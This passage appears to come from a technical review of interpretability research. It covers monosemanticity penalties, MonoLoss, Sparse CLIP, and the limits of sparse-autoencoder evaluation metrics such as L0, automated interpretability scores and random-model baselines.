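The two neurons are uncorrelated, because

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A+B,\;A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) - \mathrm{Var}(B) = 0$$

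Yet each neuron responds to both features. Yan and colleagues compared inputs instead of neurons, but that doesn't help, because the activations for A alone, (1, 1), and for B alone, (1, −1), are perpendicular. Their cosine similarity is zero, so the penalty is as low as it can be. The activations they measured in the Llama models can be negative, as in this example.

Rotating a layer's activations doesn't change these similarities, so the penalty, like the SAE loss in joint training, doesn't encourage features to line up with single neurons.

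The argument for the penalty starts from Elhage and colleagues' measure of interference between features. The similarity between two inputs equals the overlap between two features only if each input contains a single feature, but real texts contain many. The penalty discourages two texts about hospitals from activating the same monosemantic neurons, even though they should share some.

Penalising correlations between neurons would cause a similar problem. If features A and B often occur together, separate neurons for them would be correlated. Subtracting some of A from B's neuron could remove the correlation, but that neuron would then respond to both features.

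### MonoScore

A more direct approach is to check whether the inputs that activate a unit have something in common. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposed a score based on this idea for image models. *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calls it MonoScore and turns it into a training loss.

The score needs an image encoder, a network that converts each image $n$ into a vector $h_n$ of length 1. The similarity of two images is the dot product $s_{nm} = h_n \cdot h_m$. For unit $k$, let $a_n$ be its activation on image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the dataset. MonoScore is the average similarity of all pairs of images, weighted by how strongly the unit fires on both:

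$$MS_k = \frac{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m}$$

For example, suppose a unit has activations of 1 and 1 on two photos of polar bears and 0.5 on a photo of a football match. The encoder gives them the vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The polar bears have a similarity of 0.8, and the football photo has similarities of 0 and 0.6 to them. The score is

$$\frac{1\times 0.8 + 0.5\times 0 + 0.5\times 0.6}{1 + 0.5 + 0.5} = \frac{1.1}{2} = 0.55$$

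If the unit didn't fire on the football photo, the score would be 0.8.

A dataset of 65,536 images has more than 2 billion pairs, so computing the score this way is slow. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues avoid the pairs by adding up three quantities in one pass over the images:

$$u = \sum_n a_n, \qquad v = \sum_n a_n^2, \qquad w = \sum_n a_n h_n$$

Squaring the length of $w$ multiplies every image's term by every other image's term. Each pair therefore appears twice, and each image also appears once with itself, which adds $a_n^2$ because $h_n$ has length 1. Subtracting those extra terms leaves the sum over pairs, and the same works for $u^2$:

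$$MS_k = \frac{\lVert w\rVert^2 - v}{u^2 - v}$$

In the example, $u = 2.5$, $v = 2.25$ and $w = (1.8,\,1.1)$, so the score is (4.45 − 2.25)/(6.25 − 2.25), which is again 0.55. On 65,536 images, this reduced the time from about 25 minutes to 1.2 seconds.

The training loss uses the average score of the units active in each batch:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{base}} + \lambda\,\big(1 - \overline{MS}\big)$$

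Unlike decorrelation, this penalises the neurons A + B and A − B if images of A and B are dissimilar according to the encoder. But a unit can also raise its score by firing on fewer images, and the added term doesn't stop many units from representing the same concept. The base loss has to preserve the information the model needs. In an SAE, the reconstruction error does this, since a dictionary whose latents all detected cats would reconstruct other images badly.

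### MonoLoss in SAEs on frozen encoders

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues first trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on activations from three frozen image encoders. Two of these, CLIP and SigLIP2, learned from captioned images, and the third, a vision transformer (ViT), learned from labelled images. Adding MonoLoss usually raised the average MonoScore. For BatchTopK SAEs, which choose the strongest latents across a whole batch, the score rose from 0.361 to 0.514 with CLIP on one dataset and from 0.245 to 0.646 with the ViT on another. Reconstruction by BatchTopK SAEs barely changed with CLIP and SigLIP2 but worsened more with the ViT.

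They also measured class purity on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labelled classes. Class purity is the share of the images activating a latent that belong to the most common class among them, averaged over latents. The table shows purity without and with MonoLoss.

| SAE type | CLIP | SigLIP2 | Supervised ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.144 → 0.462 | 0.233 → 0.326 | 0.152 → 0.723 |
| TopK | 0.159 → 0.251 | 0.340 → 0.416 | 0.128 → 0.431 |
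| JumpReLU | 0.208 → 0.446 | 0.249 → 0.337 | 0.287 → 0.609 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.002 → 0.007 | 0.037 → 0.077 | 0.002 → 0.004 |

Purity rose in all 12 cases. The measure counts weak activations as much as strong ones. Low purity doesn't always mean that a latent is polysemantic. A latent for dogs in general would have low purity, because each breed is a separate class in ImageNet. A latent can also have high purity without covering its class. If it fires only on three photos of pandas and misses all the others, its purity is 1.

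Examples from across the activation range also suggest that MonoLoss makes latents more consistent. In the SAE trained without it, one latent fired most strongly on polar bears and icy scenes, but its weaker examples included sports and food. The latent with the same number in the SAE trained with MonoLoss fired mostly on bears across the whole range. Some latents trained with MonoLoss still responded to unrelated concepts, such as one for goats that also fired weakly on trucks and insects.

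Stronger MonoLoss also left fewer usable latents. At the highest setting on SigLIP2, nearly 40% of the latents had a score of zero, though few did on the ViT. None of these experiments changed the encoders.

### MonoLoss when the encoder changes

In a second set of experiments, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues fine-tuned two image models, ResNet-50 and a small version of CLIP. When they applied MonoLoss to the last layer, the models overfit to a fixed subset of images that kept the score high, so they added a new linear layer before the classifier and applied the loss there. The gradient still reached the encoder, but the units they examined were in the new layer.

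They tried four strengths of the loss, and the table gives the range of accuracies.

| Model | Dataset | Without MonoLoss | With MonoLoss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 80.34% | 80.25–80.93% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 98.26% | 98.37–98.43% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 88.05% | 88.12–88.29% |
| CLIP | ImageNet | 78.45% | 78.34–78.52% |
| CLIP | CIFAR-10 | 98.09% | 98.00–98.20% |
| CLIP | CIFAR-100 | 88.04% | 88.32–88.47% |

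The paper describes consistent gains, but in three of the six rows some strengths did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. The best gain on CIFAR-10 was 17 more images classified correctly out of 10,000 in the test set. MonoLoss did little or no harm to accuracy, which counts against Wang and colleagues' concern if the units did become more monosemantic.

The evidence that MonoLoss makes units more monosemantic is mostly a set of example images. In ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 without MonoLoss, a highly ranked unit fired on 2,837 images, including frogs, ships and airplanes. With MonoLoss, the unit of the same rank fired on 73 images, all of horses. That unit looks monosemantic, but each CIFAR-10 split has at least 1,000 horses, so it misses more than nine in ten of them.

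A high MonoScore doesn't guarantee that a unit responds to a single concept either. In the CLIP model fine-tuned without MonoLoss, one unit that responded to dogs, airplanes and horses scored 0.806. Its paired unit in the model trained with MonoLoss responded to frogs and scored 0.881. The paper doesn't report average purity for the fine-tuned models, so it's unclear how typical these examples are.

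### One encoder as target and test

MonoScore depends on which images the image encoder embeds similarly. If the encoder gives polar bears and ski slopes similar embeddings because both are white, a unit that fires on both can score well. Training on the score can produce more such units, and evaluating the result with the same encoder would count them as improvements.

For fine-tuning, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues took the similarities from a frozen copy of the small CLIP model, which is also the model they fine-tuned in half of the experiments. They don't report MonoScores from a second encoder. Class purity provides a partial check for the SAEs because it uses human labels, but the fine-tuning results have no such check. The team acknowledges that the score depends on the quality of the encoder and suggests combining several encoders.

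Pach and colleagues were more careful when they introduced the score. They judged units from CLIP with a separate image encoder, DINOv2, and compared the scores with human judgement. In 1,000 questions, people chose which of two sets of strongly activating images seemed more focused on one thing, and they agreed with the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% when the scores differed by less than 0.1 and 93.5% for the largest differences. However, none of the models or SAEs had been trained using the score, so the study doesn't show that people would agree as often about units trained to raise it.

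### An image-text model with sparse units from the start

Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, trained a sparse model from scratch without any penalty on its units. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and learns to give an image and its caption similar vectors, and an unrelated image and caption dissimilar vectors. The team added a ReLU to the last layer of both encoders, so that no output entry can be negative, and made the output 72 times wider, with 55,296 entries.

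The ReLU rules out the kind of mixing that decorrelation allows. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) both use both units, and they are perpendicular only because one entry is negative. A ReLU removes negative entries, so two vectors can be perpendicular only if no unit is active in both. Pushing unrelated images and captions apart therefore encourages the model to use different units for them. *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* (2025) describes earlier work in which a non-negative constraint made contrastive models' features much sparser and more monosemantic.

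In small-scale tests on 15 million image-text pairs, a wider output improved accuracy only with the ReLU, and the ReLU lowered accuracy without the extra width. An L1 penalty and a TopK rule both did worse than the ReLU. They cut the number of active units sharply from the start, while the ReLU reduced it more gradually.

Qin and colleagues then trained two full-sized sparse models and a dense one on 2.2 billion pairs. The second sparse model has a lower cap on the factor that multiplies similarities in the loss, which makes it sparser.

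| Measure | Dense | Sparse | Sparser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active units per input | 768 of 768 | About 365 of 55,296 | About 260 of 55,296 |
| Average accuracy, six general image tests | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet accuracy | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| Finding the right image for a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |
| Finding the right caption for an image | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |

The sparse models classify images about as well as the dense one but are worse at matching images with captions. Qin and colleagues suggest that the sparse models focus on the main subject of an image, while captions often mention several things. The paper's claim that interpretability need not reduce performance therefore holds only for some tasks. Fewer than 1% of a sparse model's units are active at a time, but that is still equal to a third to a half of the dense model's total number of units.

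Qin and colleagues compared interpretability using Clarity, the average similarity between images that activate a unit, as measured by OpenAI's original CLIP encoder. Clarity resembles MonoScore but gives weak activations the same weight as strong ones. On ImageNet, the sparser model scored 0.559, compared with 0.519 and 0.521 for two existing SAEs and 0.485 for the dataset baseline. Because they didn't train on Clarity, training didn't directly reward their models for exploiting the encoder's errors.

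The comparison isn't direct, however, because other researchers had fitted those SAEs to different CLIP models. The team didn't fit an SAE to their own dense model or report the Clarity of its units. The result suggests that sparse training can produce units at least as coherent as those of some post-hoc SAEs, but it doesn't show how much the training improved them. It also covers only the output layer, not the neurons inside the encoders.

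Most of the units respond to both images and text, which makes them easy to name. The team fed the model 98,619 words and labelled each unit with the ones that activated it most. A unit for "British" responded to images of currency, buildings and food, and in text mainly to the names of cities. One could call this a single broad concept or several related ones.

Saved copies of the model from different stages of training show that units can change meaning. One unit responded to red fruits and assorted creatures, then to rose hips, and finally to dog roses, though it still responded to their hips. Another responded to goatees, then to Ryan Gosling, then to David Beckham. Qin and colleagues don't know whether such changes reflect learning or noise.

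## Whether sparse-autoencoder scores can show fewer polysemantic units

Much of the evidence that sparse training makes models more interpretable consists of better SAE scores. SAEs fitted to the new model need fewer active latents, damage its predictions less, or have latents that are easier to describe. All of these scores can improve while just as many latents respond to unrelated things, especially if the score was part of the training loss.

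### How L0 can fall without less polysemanticity

Suppose feature A is present on 10% of tokens and feature B on 1%, and B occurs only where A does. For example, A could be "starts with S" and B the word "short". Both features have strength 1 and perpendicular directions of length 1. With a separate latent for each, the expected L0 is 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11. If B's latent absorbs A wherever both occur, only one latent fires on those tokens and the expected L0 falls to 0.10.

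| What happens where A and B occur together | L0 | Average L1 norm | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both latents fire | 0.11 | 0.110 | 0 |
| Only B's latent fires, and it writes A and B | 0.10 | 0.104 | 0 |
| Only A's latent fires, and B is lost | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.01 |
| The model no longer writes A, and B's latent fires | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0 |

Absorption lowers L0 by 9% and keeps the reconstruction perfect, so it looks like a pure improvement on those two measures, even though A's latent now misses a tenth of the tokens where A is present. Neither latent responds to unrelated things before or after absorption.

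The last row is possible only if the SAE loss also trains the model. L0 has no useful gradient, but the L1 penalty used in its place does. On tokens where later layers can infer A from B, the model can stop writing A without making worse predictions. The missing A is then a property of the model, so a new SAE would find the same exception. An absorption test could miss it, as with the ParityTransformer's codes.

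A model can also lower L0 by making latents more polysemantic. Suppose two unrelated features each appear independently on 10% of tokens, and the model starts using one direction for both. The two separate latents contributed 0.20 to L0, but the single latent that replaces them fires on 19% of tokens and contributes 0.19. A lower L0 therefore doesn't show whether latents have become more or less polysemantic.

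Mencattini and colleagues define polysemanticity by comparing each latent's direction $\hat v_i$ with the directions $v_\ell$ of the true concepts:

$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1-\max_{\ell}\,\cos^2(\hat v_i,\,v_\ell)\Big)$$

A latent that points along a single concept adds 0 to the sum, and an equal mixture of two perpendicular concepts adds ½. In the example, $P$ is 0 when the latents are separate, and absorption raises it to 0.25. By this definition, B's latent is polysemantic, although it fires only for "short". If the model stops writing A on "short" tokens, $P$ returns to 0, but A's latent still has its exceptions.

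Under their simplifying assumptions, every monosemantic SAE obeys a conservation law:

$$\text{squared error} + L0 = \text{average number of concepts present}$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.11. Separate latents give 0 + 0.11, and leaving out B gives 0.01 + 0.10. Absorption gives 0 + 0.10, which is lower than any monosemantic SAE can achieve. An SAE that lowers its L0 without increasing its error may therefore have done so by mixing concepts. The law is harder to apply when comparing two different models, because a sparsely trained model might also represent fewer concepts per token.

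Researchers don't know the true concept directions in a language model, so they can't calculate $P$ for it. Mencattini and colleagues instead derived a condition that any practical measure should meet. Among the best available SAEs, those that score as more monosemantic should need more active latents or have a larger error. They applied this condition to existing SAEs for Gemma and GPT-2. No widely used measure clearly met it, and automated interpretability did worse than far simpler measures.

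### SAEs on untrained transformers

A transformer with random weights has learned nothing from text, so it is a useful baseline for these scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fitted TopK SAEs to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE had 64 latents per activation dimension, with 32 latents active per token.

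The experiment compared each trained model with three untrained versions. The first had the model's original weights from before training. The second had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and the third was similar but kept the trained embeddings. A further control gave the trained model a new random vector for every token it read, so that no word had a consistent representation.

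The researchers scored 100 latents from each SAE with fuzzing, a version of automated interpretability scoring in which a language model judges whether the latent fires on the highlighted tokens in a passage. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control with random inputs scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider for the smallest model.

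Several other measures also failed to separate the versions clearly, including a second automated score and the accuracy of the SAE's reconstructions. The loss gap can't separate them either, because a random model predicts text badly with or without an SAE. The automated score also seems to depend little on the SAE itself. On the 1-billion-parameter model, an SAE with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active at a time scored about as well as the standard one, though it reconstructed activations much worse.

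Token entropy, which measures how widely a latent's strongest activations spread over different tokens, did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models, while most latents in the random models fired on one or a few tokens. The trained models also had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion of the paper, one commenter argued that the scores are similar because random models still have single-token latents, which are the easiest to describe. Another blamed the evaluation methods and was willing to bet that latents from random models are much worse.

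In their discussion, Heap and colleagues also quote an earlier control by Bricken and colleagues, who fitted an SAE to a random version of their one-layer model. Many latents fired on a single token, such as "span" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as code, and Bricken's team couldn't find sensible interpretations for them. Heap and colleagues note that automated scores did distinguish the random model from the trained one in that experiment.

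A latent that fires only on the word "papers" is monosemantic, so a high score for it is correct. The results show that a latent can be monosemantic without reflecting anything the model has learned. In sparse training, a penalty could raise the automated score by making more latents track single tokens, so anyone comparing a sparsely trained model with an ordinary one should check whether token entropy has fallen.

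### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. They began with artificial data containing 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features present at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents to match the number of features.

When all features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. A BatchTopK SAE, for example, had latents close to only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9% of them, so it was possible to find the features. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE found 43% of the features and the others found 7–9%, mostly the most common ones.

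The team then trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, along with three restricted versions. The first had fixed random decoder directions. The second could change its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had fixed random encoder directions and learned only its thresholds and decoder. The table shows averages over three runs of BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents.

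| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Sparse probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Decoder close to random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The causal editing test changes latents to alter one fact while leaving others intact. For instance, the model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

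According to the paper's abstract, the restricted SAEs match ordinary ones, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The two restricted scores come from different SAEs, and neither SAE does well on both tests. Across all models and layers, ordinary SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Causal editing scores differed little outside this layer, with every SAE between 0.48 and 0.54 on the two other layers tested.

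The SAE with a nearly random decoder can still learn a lot. A decoder direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to any feature perpendicular to that starting direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a latent has almost no chance of aligning with a given feature, but they count only similarities of 0.8 or more as alignment. The SAE's encoder, which determines when each latent fires, can also learn freely.

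The same issue affects the automated interpretability results. The SAE with a nearly random decoder scored 0.88, and the ordinary SAE scored 0.90. But this score depends only on when latents fire, so the SAE with a random encoder is a better control, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. The automated score can therefore detect firing patterns that are close to random, and works better than the abstract suggests.

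Sparse probing looks like weaker evidence because, as Korznikov and colleagues point out, some latents will match a concept by chance when there are tens of thousands to choose from. Replacing learned decoder directions with random ones lowered the sparse-probing score by about 0.03, roughly twice the ParityTransformer's lead over a TopK SAE on the same kind of test. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

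### Other definitions of a polysemantic latent

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared SAE latents with the original model's units using labelled text. Their score measures how well a unit's activations separate $k$ classes, such as news topics:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

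Here $f_i$ is the distribution of the unit's activations on class $i$, $M$ is the average of these distributions, and $H$ is entropy. The score is 0 if the distributions are the same for every class and 1 if they don't overlap. The table gives averages for Gemma-2-2B.

| Labels | Original units | SAE, 16,000 latents | SAE, 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
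| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| DBpedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |

SAE latents scored higher every time, but a unit can separate classes without being monosemantic. For example, a latent that always has the value 1 on sports news and 2 on business news separates them perfectly while responding to both. The score also favours sparse units, because it is set to 1 whenever all of a unit's activations come from one class. A latent that fires on a single labelled example therefore gets a perfect score, whatever it responds to. The original units are also a weak baseline, because they are single coordinates of the model's hidden state.

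The team also tried to remove one class from the model's representation without affecting the others. When they reduced each activation according to how typical it was of the class, SAE latents worked better than the original units in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they switched off the units most active for the class, SAE latents did better in only 19 of 40. Switching off monosemantic latents should have little effect on other classes, so this suggests that many of the latents most active for one class also help represent others.

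Most evaluations also give every latent the same weight. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) call a latent monosemantic if the inputs that activate it strongly enough share a coherent meaning. But they argue that the latents responsible for most of the activation should count for more. Across the SAEs they examined, the ten latents that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and over 30% in some SAEs.

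Suppose an SAE has 10,000 latents, and its ten most frequent ones score 0.5 for interpretability while the rest score 0.9. The plain average is 0.90. The activation-weighted average is 0.87 if those ten account for 7.8% of total activation, and 0.78 if they account for 30%. Zhang and Wang found that the latents with the largest shares of activation were less interpretable and more likely to duplicate one another.

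In 17 of 18 combinations of architecture and width, their GPT-2 SAEs with fewer active latents had more concentrated activation. Training a model for a low L0 could likewise concentrate its activation in a few polysemantic latents that hardly change the average score.

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, tried to train for less mixing directly. His goal is "atomic" latents, each representing one concept from one underlying subspace. A small second SAE learns to rebuild the decoder directions $d_i$ of the main SAE from a shared dictionary of 1,800 directions. The main SAE's loss includes a penalty that is largest for directions the second SAE can rebuild easily:

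$$p_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i-\hat d_i\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Levinson's "joint training" applies only to the two SAEs, and the language model stays frozen. The penalty targets latents that combine directions found elsewhere in the dictionary. It could miss a latent that represents two unrelated concepts when no other latent represents either one, because little in the training objective pushes the second SAE to learn either direction.

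On GPT-2 Large, the penalty reduced the average correlation between latents' firing by 7.5% relative to the baseline, an ordinary SAE. The reduction is only about 2% relative to four other ordinary SAEs, which had a lower average correlation than the baseline. The average fuzzing score, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.230 to 0.248. Inserting the SAE trained with the penalty raised the model's loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the baseline.

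Training the two SAEs together without the penalty had no systematic effect, so the penalty probably caused the changes. The fuzzing score was not part of the loss, so its improvement is more convincing than a lower penalty would be. But when Levinson matched each latent with its closest counterpart in the ordinary SAE, only 51.6% scored higher than their counterparts.

One of his examples shows why the score is a poor guide to whether a latent mixes meanings. An ordinary latent for the word "too" covered both "too hot" and "me too", and scored 0.727. With the penalty, separate latents for the two meanings scored 0.681 and 0.174. The mixed latent scored highest, presumably because it is easier to predict that a latent fires on "too" than to predict which uses of the word it fires on.

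### Checking a sparsely trained model

Several checks can make a better score more convincing, though each leaves some explanations open.

| Check | What it can rule out | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| New SAEs fitted in the same way to both models | The improvement exists only for the SAE that trained with the model | The model itself has merged features |
| A measure that was not in the training loss | Training improved only the score it optimised | Both measures have the same flaw |
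| Ratings by people who don't know which model a unit comes from | The raters' expectations affected the result | The unit has meanings that the examples didn't include |
| Causal edits | The unit has no effect on the model's output | The unit has a second meaning |
| Random models and partly random SAEs | The data, the architecture or the size of the dictionary produces the whole score | The improvement over random comes from something other than less mixing |

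The new SAEs in the Shakespeare experiment, for example, couldn't rule out merging within the model. A measure that isn't part of the loss also has to be independent of it in practice, and a MonoScore computed with the image encoder used in training isn't.

Causal edits are more informative about polysemanticity if researchers check for side effects. If a latent seems to respond to both academic citations and Korean text, researchers can switch it off on each kind of text and see whether predictions get worse on both. This tests only meanings they already suspect, so it works best after they have read examples from the latent's whole activation range.

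Random baselines should match the method being tested. A model with a sparse bottleneck should be compared with an untrained model that has the same bottleneck, because the architecture alone might make many codes fire on single tokens, and a comparison with an ordinary random transformer wouldn't detect that effect.

Blind ratings come closest to counting polysemantic units, but they need larger samples than most of these experiments used. Raters would need to examine about 290 latents from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the share of polysemantic latents from 30% to 20%, at the usual 5% significance level. The SoLU raters took one to two minutes per neuron, so rating both samples at that pace would take 10 to 20 hours, or longer if raters also read weak activations. The benefit of joint training varied between runs at one layer of the Shakespeare model, so the sample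 should also cover several independently trained pairs of models.
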